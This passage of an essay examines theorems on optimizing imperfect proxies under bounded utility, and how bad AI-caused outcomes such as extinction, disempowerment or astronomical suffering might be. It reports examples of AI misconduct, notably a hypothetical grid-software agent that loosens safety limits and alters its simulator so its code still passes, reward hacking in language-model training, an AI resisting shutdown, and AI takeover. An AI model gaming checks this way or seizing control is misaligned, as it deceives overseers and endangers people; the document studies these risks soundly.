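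Neth points out that one can accept Actual Balance without believing that goodness comes in exact amounts, because only the order of states matters. The order also doesn't have to be complete, so people who avoided bounded utility by giving up the requirement to rank every pair of options can accept Actual Balance too, as long as they can still rank the relevant states against the present.

All of this assumes that everybody knows which world will result. Neth sketches an extension to uncertain prospects, in which each attribute's level becomes its expected level, and his results still hold. But true utility then depends only on these averages, so it can differ from expected utility. With an even chance of a world where x + y = 6 or one where x + y = −10, the average total is −2, and σ(−2) is about 0.12. Applying σ to each world and then averaging gives about 0.50. So the extension doesn't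 show that an S-shaped rescaling is harmless when people choose between risks.

### How much Actual Balance assumes

A sceptic could reply that Actual Balance comes close to assuming what the defender wants to prove. Theorem 1 shows that the omitted attributes end up at their floors, and Actual Balance says that a world with one of them at its floor is worse than the present. Together, these directly imply that the outcome is worse than the present.

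The sceptic is right about the logic, but Actual Balance is still a useful assumption because people can judge whether it holds one attribute at a time. It plainly holds if an objective omits breathable air, since no amount of anything else would make up for having none. Whether it holds is much less obvious if the objective omits only the variety of videos on a website.

Whether Actual Balance holds also depends on how the attributes combine. The recommendation system started with 2 units each of revenue and engagement quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being. If true utility is the sum of the four, the starting point scores 16. A site with no well-being could still have about 5.77 units of each other attribute and score 17.3, as could a site with no diversity, so Actual Balance fails. If true utility is the product, the starting point scores 144 and every state without well-being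 scores 0, so Actual Balance holds.

Yet even with the sum, the robot does harm by reducing the total from 16 to 14.1. Actual Balance doesn't cover this case because it concerns the loss of one omitted attribute, while the robot removes both. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for harm. One could weaken it to cover this case by requiring only that every feasible state with all omitted attributes at their floors be worse than the status quo. But that would strengthen the sceptic's complaint, because the weaker condition is almost exactly the conclusion.

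The defender still needs the third step of the argument, the claim that some omitted attributes matter enough to make the final state disastrous. Actual Balance does improve the argument, because it replaces an assumption about the shape of the whole utility function with a judgement about particular attributes.

### How long the long run is

Neth acknowledges that his results describe only where optimization ends up. They don't show how quickly it gets there or whether people benefit on the way. He says any result about speed would need stronger assumptions about the path.

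His example shows how much the path can matter. A world with 3 units each of happiness and beauty uses only 16 of its 20 units of resources. Suppose the robot first spends the spare resources on happiness. Happiness rises to about 3.58 with no loss of beauty, and the total rises from 6 to 6.58. After that, the robot has to take resources from beauty, and by the time happiness reaches 4, beauty has fallen to 2 and the total is back at 6. Stopping the robot at any point in between leaves the total higher than it was at the start.

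*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that this shape is common when the true reward is bounded. Under fairly general conditions, as optimization of a proxy gets stronger, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction once, at a point the paper calls the hacking threshold. If there is a threshold, optimization helps people at first and harms them only after passing it.

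The sceptic can therefore reasonably object that a proof about the endpoint doesn't apply to a system that stops early. Neth himself suggests letting a system optimize a proxy until things start to get worse, then switching it off and looking for a better proxy. This plan only requires people to notice whether true utility is rising or falling, not to measure it. He admits that noticing this can be hard, because some effects arrive late and other events can hide them. He also acknowledges that the system has to let people switch it off.

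In the example, there is little opportunity to notice the damage as it happens. If beauty can fall no lower than −10, the robot raises happiness from 4 to about 4.32 while beauty falls from 2 to −10. Nearly all the damage comes with this last small gain in happiness, and anyone who watches only happiness, the proxy, sees a slight improvement.

### Measuring the loss

A proof that people end up worse off leaves open whether they end up *far* worse off, which is what the defender set out to show. For this, Neth defines two measures of proxy loss:

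- *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility of the robot's final state.
- *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the status quo minus the true utility of the robot's final state.

The ideal loss is never smaller than the actual loss, because the best feasible state is at least as good as the status quo. Minimal Balance ensures that the ideal loss is positive, and Actual Balance ensures that the actual loss is positive. If beauty has a lowest value of 0 and true utility is x + y, the ideal loss is about 2.4. The actual loss is 1.75 if x and y both start at 3, and −0.25, a small gain, if they both start at 2.

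Neth uses ideal loss to decide when a proxy is good enough. Finding out what people truly value and optimizing that would have some cost. Paying it beats maximizing the proxy if the cost is no greater than the ideal loss. (If several states tie for the highest proxy score, he suggests using the one that is worst for people.)

These measures require a numerical scale, which Actual Balance did not need. Multiplying every utility and cost by the same positive constant doesn't change the answers, but an S-shaped rescaling does. For a world that starts at 3 and 3, the actual loss with beauty's floor at 0 is about 15% of the loss with the floor at −10 on the x + y scale, but only about 1.2% on the S-shaped scale. Both scales rank the outcomes identically.

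With a utility floor, we can also express the actual loss as a share of the largest possible loss, which is the distance from the status quo to the floor. On the S-shaped scale, the robot causes about 1.2% of the largest possible loss if beauty cannot fall below 0 and about 99.7% if it can fall to −10. Actual Balance holds in both cases.

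## Theorems that assume bounded utility from the start

Neth's balance conditions don't determine how large the loss is. To show how much people lose, one has to bound true utility above and below and work out where optimization stops. Two papers from 2026 contain proofs of this kind. A third, from 2024, doesn't assume bounded utility, but one of its main results covers every bounded utility function. The papers use "catastrophe" for very different outcomes, from reaching the worst possible state to merely gaining nothing.

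### A fall to the level of a random world

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a designer who has to commit to a proxy before an AI agent learns how its environment works. The agent then chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy score. True utility, which they call true reward, always lies between −1 and 1.

They compare the result with two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the highest expected true utility of any plan that someone could choose without information about the environment or what people want. For example, if an untrained neural network controls a humanoid robot, the robot will probably fall over. It achieves nothing but leaves the world as it was, so the contemporary value represents the status quo.

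The *primordial value* is the highest expected true utility achievable by choosing an objective without any information about what people want and having a fully informed agent optimize it. Suppose a superintelligent robot maximizes the output of an untrained network that turns camera images into scores. It will do everything it can to produce the highest-scoring images, and the world it creates may look nothing like ours. Marklund and colleagues take the primordial value to be close to 0, because they expect the vast majority of outcomes to be worth almost nothing to people.

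They place a *safety threshold* between the two baselines and call expected performance below it catastrophic. An agent that tried to minimize true utility could do much worse than the primordial value, but they say they don't mean that kind of outcome. They mean a fall from the present to somewhere near 0, on a scale that continues down to −1. The proof replaces every negative utility with 0, so it hardly depends on how low the floor is.

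### How much information a safe proxy needs

Theorem 1 gives the minimum amount of information about true utility that a proxy must contain for performance to reach the threshold. It uses three quantities:

- T is the safety threshold.
- b is a baseline term, the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the utility that such optimization produces.
- a is attainability, the highest chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome it aims for, averaged over the environments it might face.

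The proxy then needs at least this many bits:

(1/a) × (T log₂(T/b) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b)))

If T is 0.5 and b is 0.01, the second factor is about 2.33. If a is one in a million, the total is about 2.3 million bits. A designer who supplies less information than this gets an expected true utility below 0.5.

The factors multiply because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. In effect, the proxy ranks all outcomes, and the agent takes the first one on the list that it can bring about. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being available, the agent has to go about a million places down the list. So the designer needs a list whose first million or so entries are good enough on average, which takes about 2.33 bits per entry.

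The 2.3 million bits amount to only about 290 kilobytes, the plain text of a short book. But a person's choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so a designer who learned about people's values only from such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them.

Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. However, the formula counts roughly the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome from the rest, not the bits needed to describe one in full. For the second factor to reach one terabyte with T at 0.5, b would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

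The table shows how the minimum changes with the threshold and the baseline, keeping attainability at one in a million.

| Threshold T | Baseline term b | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 2.3 million bits |
| 0.5 | One in a billion | 14 million bits |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 208,000 bits |
| 0.001 | 0.00002 | 4,200 bits |

In this model, a proxy with a million bits of information cannot keep expected utility at 0.5, but the theorem doesn't rule out keeping it at the looser threshold of 0.1.

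The last row matters to anyone who thinks the future could be enormously better than the present. The best possible outcome scores at most 1, so on their view the present scores only slightly above 0, as does any threshold below it. This lowers the minimum amount of information a proxy needs. A proxy with 4,200 bits could still be unsafe, because meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee success.

### Why competence causes the harm

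An agent that knows nothing about its environment can rarely produce extreme outcomes, good or bad. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. If it acts at random, it will struggle even to write a change the engineers accept.

Now suppose the agent is superintelligent, and its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent can reduce them by loosening the limits, and it can change the simulator so that its code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The designer could fix this fault after discovering it, but there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

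Limiting the agent's capabilities can therefore help. In a result the paper calls *Goldilocks' Law*, the agent is now penalized for departing from the default plans, which are the best available without information. For any positive amount of information, however small, some proxy containing no more than that amount beats the contemporary value at some level of optimization pressure. The only substantial condition is that some default plans must sometimes be better than others.

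The proof uses a proxy equal to true utility multiplied by a small number, plus random noise. Under slight optimization pressure, the agent moves a little towards plans with high proxy scores. The noise affects the scores of good and bad plans equally on average, so the small utility term makes the agent's choices slightly better.

The law offers limited reassurance because it applies to a proxy built in this way, whereas a real proxy might have errors that favour bad plans from the start. It also gives neither the size of the gain nor a way to find the right amount of pressure.

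### What happens if outcomes resemble each other

Theorem 1 assumes that the true utilities of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned one world was terrible would then learn nothing about the value of another world that differs by a single atom. Human values aren't like this, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. They also assume that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which ones are good.

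Theorem 2 partly relaxes the first assumption. It assumes that outcomes fall into known groups, with equal utilities within each group and independent utilities across groups. The formula stays the same, but *a* is now the chance that the agent can reach a given group, which may be much higher than the chance that it can reach a particular outcome.

Suppose each group has a million members, each plan leads to one definite outcome, and each member independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being available. The chance that at least one member of a group is available is then about 63%. With T at 0.5 and b at 0.01, the minimum drops from 2.3 million bits to about 4 bits.

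Marklund and colleagues argue that generalization is unlikely to help this much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, either all members of a group are attainable or none are, so a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the minimum stays at 2.3 million bits.

This is reasonable for two worlds that differ by an atom, but much less so for all the worlds in which people flourish, which can be equally good yet physically very different. The claim that a safe proxy needs an enormous amount of information therefore depends on values being too irregular to sort into large, varied groups.

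### Proxies that lead to the worst state

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, by Cross, Cymbalista, Harwood and Faustino, uses a stricter definition of catastrophe. A proxy is catastrophic if unlimited optimization brings expected true utility down to the lowest true utility of any possible state, regardless of the initial probabilities of the states and the optimizer used. An optimizer is any procedure that moves probability towards states with high proxy scores until nearly all of it lies on states with scores close to the maximum.

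In this model, researchers test whether an agent's proxy is close enough to true utility before deploying it, and the question is whether a catastrophic proxy could pass. In the simplest version, there are finitely many states, all scores lie between 0 and 1, and the test limits the share of states on which the proxy and true utility disagree. If people give no state a perfect score of 1, a proxy can be catastrophic with a single error, by giving the worst state a 1 and scoring every other state correctly.

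The example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches.

| What the trains do | True utility | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

One possible optimizer, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies each state's initial probability by e^(k × proxy score) and then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Larger values of k mean stronger optimization. If the four states start equally likely, expected true utility is 0.5 at k = 0, about 0.26 at k = 10 and about 0.006 at k = 50.

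With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and the test would have to exclude even one error in all of them. The requirement is looser if people regard some states as perfect. A catastrophic proxy then has to misjudge every perfect state as well as the worst one, because otherwise some optimizer could settle on a perfect state. (This version of the result requires true utility to take at least three different values.)

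The paper also covers continuous worlds, such as one whose states are the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The test samples states at random, and the proxy passes if the chance that it differs from true utility by more than α is below β. A catastrophic proxy can pass however small α and β are. It is built by adding a spike to true utility at the worst state, thin enough that random samples rarely land on it.

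In a one-dimensional example, true utility is x, which ranges from 0 to 1, so the worst state is x = 0. States are sampled uniformly, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01. The proxy falls linearly from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 0.005, then rises linearly to 0.95 at x = 1. Its error is at most 0.05 beyond x = 0.005, so it passes the test, but its highest score is at the worst state.

If a Boltzmann optimizer starts with all states equally likely, expected true utility rises from 0.5 to about 0.93 at k = 50, then falls to about 0.01 at k = 200. The proxy is a good guide under moderate optimization, and the catastrophe appears only when the optimizer is strong enough to find the spike.

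### When the proxy is close everywhere

The result changes completely if the proxy is close to true utility in every state, not just in most of them. Call true utility f and the proxy g, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. Let x be the best state for people and y the state with the highest proxy score. Then:

f(y) ≥ g(y) − ε ≥ g(x) − ε ≥ f(x) − 2ε

The first and last steps hold because the functions differ by at most ε. The middle step holds because y has the highest proxy score. So optimizing the proxy leaves people at most 2ε below the best they could have had. If the proxy is off by at most 0.1 everywhere, they lose at most 0.2. The spiked proxy is off by at most 0.1 in more than 99% of states, but people can still lose everything when it is optimized.

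A bounded utility scale can make this guarantee's condition easier to meet, although the guarantee doesn't require a utility floor. In the earlier world where true utility is σ(x) + σ(y), happiness and beauty each contribute between 0 and 1. A proxy that ignores beauty and assigns σ(x) + 0.5 is always within 0.5 of true utility, so optimizing it leaves true utility at most 1 point below the best achievable on a scale of 2, however scarce beauty becomes. If beauty's contribution could fall forever, no finite ε would bound the proxy's error. This helps the sceptic's case, although losing half of all value could still be a disaster.

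The condition is hard to check in practice. No finite number of samples can show that a proxy is close to true utility everywhere, because the two could differ greatly at a state that wasn't sampled. Researchers would also need some limit on how sharply the proxy and true utility can change from one state to the next.

### Proxies that include every attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems concern proxies that omit some of the attributes people care about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* also covers proxies that increase with every such attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. Optimizing a proxy of this second kind leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can increase without another decreasing.

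If the feasible attribute levels are bounded, this kind of proxy can at worst lead to the point on the frontier that is worst for people. In the paper's example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that reward both would still lead it to sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

The lowest point on the frontier can be far above the utility floor. In Neth's example, true utility is the sum of happiness (x) and beauty (y), and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so the highest possible total is about 6.64. If neither can fall below 0, the lowest total on the frontier is about 4.25, while the utility floor is 0. If both can fall to −10, the lowest total on the frontier is about −5.7, and the floor is −20.

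In worlds like these, a proxy that values every attribute cannot lead to the lowest possible utility, because the state with all attributes at their minimum can always be improved. Such a proxy can be fully catastrophic only if the feasible region has an unusual shape, which the paper calls "not terribly natural".

Like the sceptic, Cross and colleagues point out that such proofs don't show that bad proxies are likely. Estimating the likelihood would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. A natural choice would give simpler functions a higher probability, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. By choosing the language, one can make a given function's probability arbitrarily high or low.

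Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy avoid this problem because their theorem covers every proxy with too little information. They instead need a probability distribution over human values, for which they make a questionable independence assumption.

### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a milder failure in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers fit a reward model to people's judgements and train a language model to score well on it. They usually add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from the starting model's. The reward is a proxy equal to true utility plus an error.

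Catastrophe here means that the proxy reward becomes arbitrarily high while true utility ends up no higher than the starting model's. It can happen when the proxy's error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function.

For instance, suppose the starting model's outputs have a 1/t³ chance of receiving a reward above t. A new model could behave normally 99% of the time and produce outputs with rewards above 1,000 the other 1% of the time. This adds about 10 or more to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. If the model instead produces outputs with rewards above a million once in 100,000 times, the gain is again about 10 or more, but the divergence is only about 0.0003, so the penalty barely discourages this.

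If true utility is bounded, it barely changes either, because replacing one output in 100,000 changes average utility by at most 1/100,000 of its range. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for any true utility with a light tail. They show only that such models exist, and think training with a fixed penalty would more likely produce a different kind of model. But when they added an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" and adjusted the penalty during training, a small language model eventually filled its answers with that word and earned rewards above a billion.

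Bounding the reward function prevents this failure, although bounding the proxy made no difference in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems. Training here maximizes an average, so capping each reward removes the benefit of rare, extreme scores. Applying a bounded function to the average itself doesn't help. A cap can also distort the objective, for example by giving a stock-trading agent the same reward for all gains above the cap and the same penalty for all losses beyond it.

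### Whether a bounded utility makes this failure easier

A second model of optimization in the same paper has no penalty. It keeps only the outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, then raises the threshold. Kwa and colleagues assume that the error is independent of true utility and has a slightly stricter kind of heavy tail. As the threshold rises, average true utility then returns to its starting level, provided that extremely high true utility is sufficiently rarer than an equally large error.

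Every bounded utility function meets that last condition, because true utility can never exceed its maximum, while the error can. An unbounded utility function might not, since outputs of very high true value could be common enough to explain many of the highest rewards. So a bounded true utility does make this failure easier, but almost entirely because of the upper bound rather than the floor.

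A bounded utility doesn't make the failure inevitable. Suppose half of all outputs are good, with a true utility of 1, and half are bad, with a true utility of 0. The table gives the share of good outputs among those above the threshold, both for standard normal errors and for errors that exceed t with probability 1/t³ (for t ≥ 1).

| Proxy reward above | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
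| 2 | 87% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 58% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 51% |

With normal errors, an extra point of true utility makes a very high reward far more likely, so nearly all the selected outputs are good. With heavy-tailed errors, a reward above 100 almost always comes from a huge error, and good outputs are hardly more likely to have one than bad outputs.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* describes a regime in which heavy-tailed errors cause further optimization to lower the expected value of the goal. That happens here as the share falls from 89% towards 50%. But people never end up worse off than at the start, so this failure alone gives little support to the argument for disaster.

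The results are worse if errors depend on true utility, and Kwa and colleagues say that errors seem to do so in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi later dropped the assumption that errors are independent of true utility. In one of their examples, true utility averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, and large errors tend to occur where it is low. Selecting for a high proxy score then drives expected true utility toward 0. In one version, it is roughly 1/m² when the proxy score exceeds a large number m.

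A lighter tail makes the goal's value fall faster in this example, to roughly 1/m³ in another version. This is because, with a lighter tail, an error of a given size becomes likely only at a lower value of the goal. The example assumes this link between errors and low values, so it shows that optimization can reach the floor but not that it usually does.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that if the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, optimizing the proxy keeps raising the goal, whether or not the goal and error are correlated. But light tails alone aren't enough. For example, if the goal has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the expected goal falls by a quarter of a point for every point gained on the proxy.

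## Where extinction and permanent disempowerment sit on the scale

None of these theorems determines how bad human extinction is. Marklund and colleagues put the primordial value close to 0 on a scale that continues down to −1, but they don't tie either number to a particular event. A finite worst case is reassuring only if it is tolerable, so we need to know which events lie near −1.

Suppose the status quo scores 100 and extinction scores 0. The utility floor could be at extinction or anywhere below it.

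| Utility floor | Loss from extinction | Largest possible loss | Extinction as a share of the largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| −100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| −9,900 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

Extinction is a loss of 100 points in every row. Rescaling the last row to run from 0 to 1 changes that figure to 0.01, but extinction is no less bad, because the figure shrinks only to fit a worst-case loss 100 times as large.

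### If nothing is worse than extinction

If extinction is the worst outcome on the scale, then "maximally bad" means that everyone dies, and the sceptic has shown only that an AI cannot do anything worse.

Some outcomes that humans survive may sit almost as low on the scale as extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or a permanent, drastic loss of its potential to develop well. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives three examples in which people need not die out. A totalitarian regime could rule the world forever, evolutionary pressures could erode everything of value, or an AI could take control and conserve humans the way humans conserve giant pandas.

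Bostrom groups these with extinction because he thinks the future could hold so much value. He argued that utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing and are neutral about risk should make reducing existential risk their overriding priority. If nearly all the value at stake lies in the future, a catastrophe that permanently prevents most of it is almost as bad as extinction, even if people survive. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), similarly defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he includes a collapse or a dystopia from which civilization can never recover.

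Cappelen and colleagues, whose argument Svarc criticizes in *Defending Alignment*, also use a broad definition. They say AI "destroys humanity" if it causes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices and control their own destiny.

These groupings depend on a value judgement. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today could rank a comfortable life under AI rule far above extinction. A single probability of "existential catastrophe" may therefore cover outcomes that such a person would place far apart on the scale.

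### If some futures are worse than extinction

A world without people contains no suffering, so a world full of suffering could be worse. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out that even futures without humans could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability.

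Forethought goes further and calls a lower bound on value "very implausible". Its example is *Common-sense Infernotopia*, a future in which all the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings who live very long lives in excruciating pain. A decision-maker can accept this future or create a technology that has probability p of painlessly ending civilization first, and otherwise produces the same future with ten times as many victims.

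If ten times as many victims make the hell ten times as bad, and the painless end scores 0, the technology is the better choice only if 10 × (1 − p) is less than 1, so p must be above 90%. (Forethought gives the condition as p below 0.1, which is correct only if p is the chance of the larger hell.) Forethought finds the tenfold judgement fairly plausible and adds that one could always make a hell twice as bad by making it much bigger. It concludes that there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be.

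The conclusion holds only if growth can be unlimited, which may be physically impossible. Forethought describes an "in-practice lower bound", where all the accessible resources of the cosmos go into making things bad, and estimates that about 10²² star systems are accessible. If a happy civilization of ordinary size is already close to the best possible future, this bound is more than 10²² times as far below zero as the best future is above it.

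So for a sceptic who accepts the tenfold judgement, the worst case is finite but not at all reassuring. To make it less bad, the sceptic would have to claim that additional suffering matters less and less as more beings suffer. Many people accept something like this about happiness, but find it much harder to accept about pain.

### How an almost correct objective could lead there

An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to keep people alive, happy or miserable, and doing so takes resources. An objective that ignores people therefore tends to lead to extinction. An objective that includes people but is specified wrongly may lead to something worse than extinction, because it gives the AI a reason to keep or create beings who can suffer.

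Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering, calls such a case a *near miss* in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. He gives two deliberately simple examples. In *SignFlip*, designers give an AI a perfect representation of human values, V, but an error reverses its sign. The AI then minimizes V, so by definition it aims for the worst future it can reach. In *MisconfiguredMinds*, designers ask for as many happy creatures as possible, but the AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it fills the cosmos with minds that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects far less suffering for a given amount of resources in the second future, because the AI isn't trying to cause any.

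In Neth's example, reversing the sign of a robot's objective does more harm than leaving something out of it. True utility is the sum of happiness and beauty, each of which can fall to −10. A robot that maximizes happiness alone ends with a true utility of about −5.7, while one that maximizes the negative of the sum ends at −20, the lowest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't cover the second robot, because they assume that the proxy increases in everything it measures.

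OpenAI reported a small real case in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Researchers were training a language model to write text with positive sentiment, with a penalty for departing too far from natural language. A bug flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model learned to write natural language with negative sentiment, which the paper described as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

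The training data can also cause a reversal. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that further training a leading reward model on 1,000 examples of harmful preferences, all from a single domain, reversed its preferences in seven other domains. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model that the reward model was built from.

These cases show that a training process can reverse an objective and still run, but they give little evidence of how often this would go unnoticed in a powerful AI. In the second case, the researchers supplied harmful data on purpose. Tomasik suggests running sanity checks and having independent teams specify the utility function, and says he hopes SignFlip is unrealistic.

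He also thinks the risk of a near miss rises and then falls as people do more alignment research. With no research, the AI's objective has nothing to do with human values, so it cannot narrowly miss them, and with perfect research its objective matches them. Nobody knows whether we are before or after the peak.

Tomasik doesn't conclude that near misses cause more suffering overall than other failures. An AI that got human values slightly wrong might still avoid the worst kinds of agony, while nothing in a paperclip maximizer's goal would stop it from simulating beings in unbearable pain if the simulations were useful. The outcome of a paperclip maximizer could then also rank below extinction on the scale, even though its goal has nothing to do with people.

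### Keeping designs away from outcomes worse than death

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Yudkowsky proposed a design principle for this problem. He calls an outcome *hyperexistential* if it is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that no simple error should be able to turn a safe design into one that would produce such an outcome. An AI that contains an exact representation of V violates this principle, because flipping a single sign would make it minimize V. It also gives extortionists a target, since the most effective threat anyone could make against it is to bring about the minimum of V.

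Designers could try to guard against a sign flip in an AI's utility function by adding a decoy term, W. Under W, the worst possible event is the appearance of a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code on it. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with those papers, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But Yudkowsky thinks an AI that can modify itself would remove W. Nobody would produce the papers if W didn't single them out, so the AI could best prevent them by leaving W out of its successor. Designers might avoid this by choosing an event that would happen at least once anyway, but they would then have to stop the AI from spending all its effort on preventing it.

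He prefers not to give an early AI a complete account of human values. It would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects that its operators hadn't approved. If it learned from examples, people would label both death and everything worse than death "bad". Reversing its objective would then not direct it toward anything worse than turning the world into paperclips.

In effect, the AI's objective ranks nothing below death, even though true utility can go lower. A commenter on Arbital, the site that hosted the proposal, pointed out that such an AI would be indifferent if it ever had to choose between extinction and something worse. Another commenter doubted that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they hate, since preferences compare one thing with another.

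Yudkowsky thinks outcomes worse than death are an unlikely result of failure. He expects most simple utility functions to "merely" kill us, and thinks designers can stay well away from the few that would do worse. He considers ordinary extinction much harder to steer clear of, because anything powerful enough to save the world is close to something that could destroy it.

### Whether a misaligned AI would spare people

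The likely outcome could also lie well above extinction, with people alive but no longer in charge. *But why would the AI kill us?*, by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, argues against expecting this. Soares considers an AI that is indifferent to people. The biosphere contains more energy than the AI would use to extract it, so the AI would extract it. Far more energy exists elsewhere, but the AI could take that too. It might also enclose or dismantle the sun, which would freeze the Earth. And it would have a reason to kill people who had built one superintelligence, because they might build another that could become a rival.

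Paul Christiano replied that Soares should look at the amounts. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. If sparing people would take so few resources, a very slight preference for or against their survival would matter more than the resources. He argues that most people and societies would spend much more than a trillionth of their resources (about $100 a year for all of humanity) on all sorts of goals, including preserving the environment and not killing people they mostly don't care about.

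Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover involves billions of deaths at around 50%. He thinks the deaths are more likely to come from other causes than from indifference. AIs at war with one another might have to grab resources quickly, and a weaker AI might carry out threats or kill people because it could not otherwise be sure of controlling them. An AI might also have plans for the Earth, such as turning it into a giant data centre.

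Soares agreed that his argument applies only to an AI that doesn't care about people at all, but he thought that making an AI care even a tiny bit was almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Christiano found this overconfident, since the one intelligent species we have observed does care somewhat about weaker creatures. Soares answered that an AI could "satisfy people's preferences" in many ways that would ruin them, for example by granting the wishes of people too unwise to use them well. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them. It isn't obvious whether being warped in this way would be better or worse than death.

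*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25% chance of human extinction, and that about half of the people then alive would die in expectation. About 15 of those 25 percentage points come from industrial expansion, and the rest come from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to kill people. The post counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their consent. It describes itself as low-effort, and its numbers are one person's guesses.

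One commenter objected that the argument that an AI would spare humanity because doing so takes few resources assumes the AI cares what fraction of its resources it gives up. Suppose sparing the Earth means giving up one galaxy out of a billion. An AI that adds up the value of galaxies, with a small bonus for human survival, will spare us only if the bonus is worth more than a whole galaxy, however many others it has left. The reply was that "slight caring" in the post means a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources. People often divide their budgets like this, but the commenter thought it was a poor description of AIs trained by reinforcement learning.

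Svarc argues that pessimists need to show that, for a wide range of goals an AI might have, pursuing power at humanity's expense is its best option. Nation states have long-term goals, favour some people over others and fight wars, but this alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. Nor is it enough that power is useful for nearly any goal. Svarc notes that a father needs some resources to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always seek more. Soares's argument does give a mechanism for one kind of AI, so the dispute is about how likely that kind is.

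### How bad it would be to survive without power

Soares said that he hadn't thought much about whether people would end up dead, in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid. To him, the difference matters little compared with losing the *cosmic endowment*, the resources that humanity might otherwise use to build a good future across the universe. Another participant objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die. Soares suspected that most people would change their minds on reflection.

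The disagreement about the scale can be made precise with Neth's two measures, actual loss and ideal loss. Suppose people keep the solar system and live at least as well as they do now, while an AI takes everything else. On a utility function that scores only present living conditions, the actual loss is zero or less. But people have kept only one of about 10²² accessible star systems, so if value is proportional to resources and they could otherwise have used all of them well, the ideal loss is almost all the possible value.

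Someone can also score the status quo on both its present conditions and its prospects. Today's world then scores high partly because of what people might still do, and losing that possibility counts as an actual loss. This is closer to what Bostrom and Ord mean by potential.

People without power also cannot correct the AI's mistakes or stop it from withdrawing what it has given them, so even a comfortable arrangement would depend on the AI's continued goodwill. Christiano considers handing over control a serious and irreversible decision that would probably be a mistake even if it didn't kill billions of people. The fatalities post also predicts a much worse future under AI control, whether or not humans survive.

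### Whether futures are either near-best or near-worthless

Forethought uses the name *Dichotomy* for the claim that every possible future is either close to the best or close to worthless. If it were true, disempowerment could not fall in the middle of the scale. The claim matters to Forethought because it would support *Maxipok*, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people acting for the impartial good should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

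Forethought splits the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it, with a catastrophe counting as 0. If an action changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, its total effect is:

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

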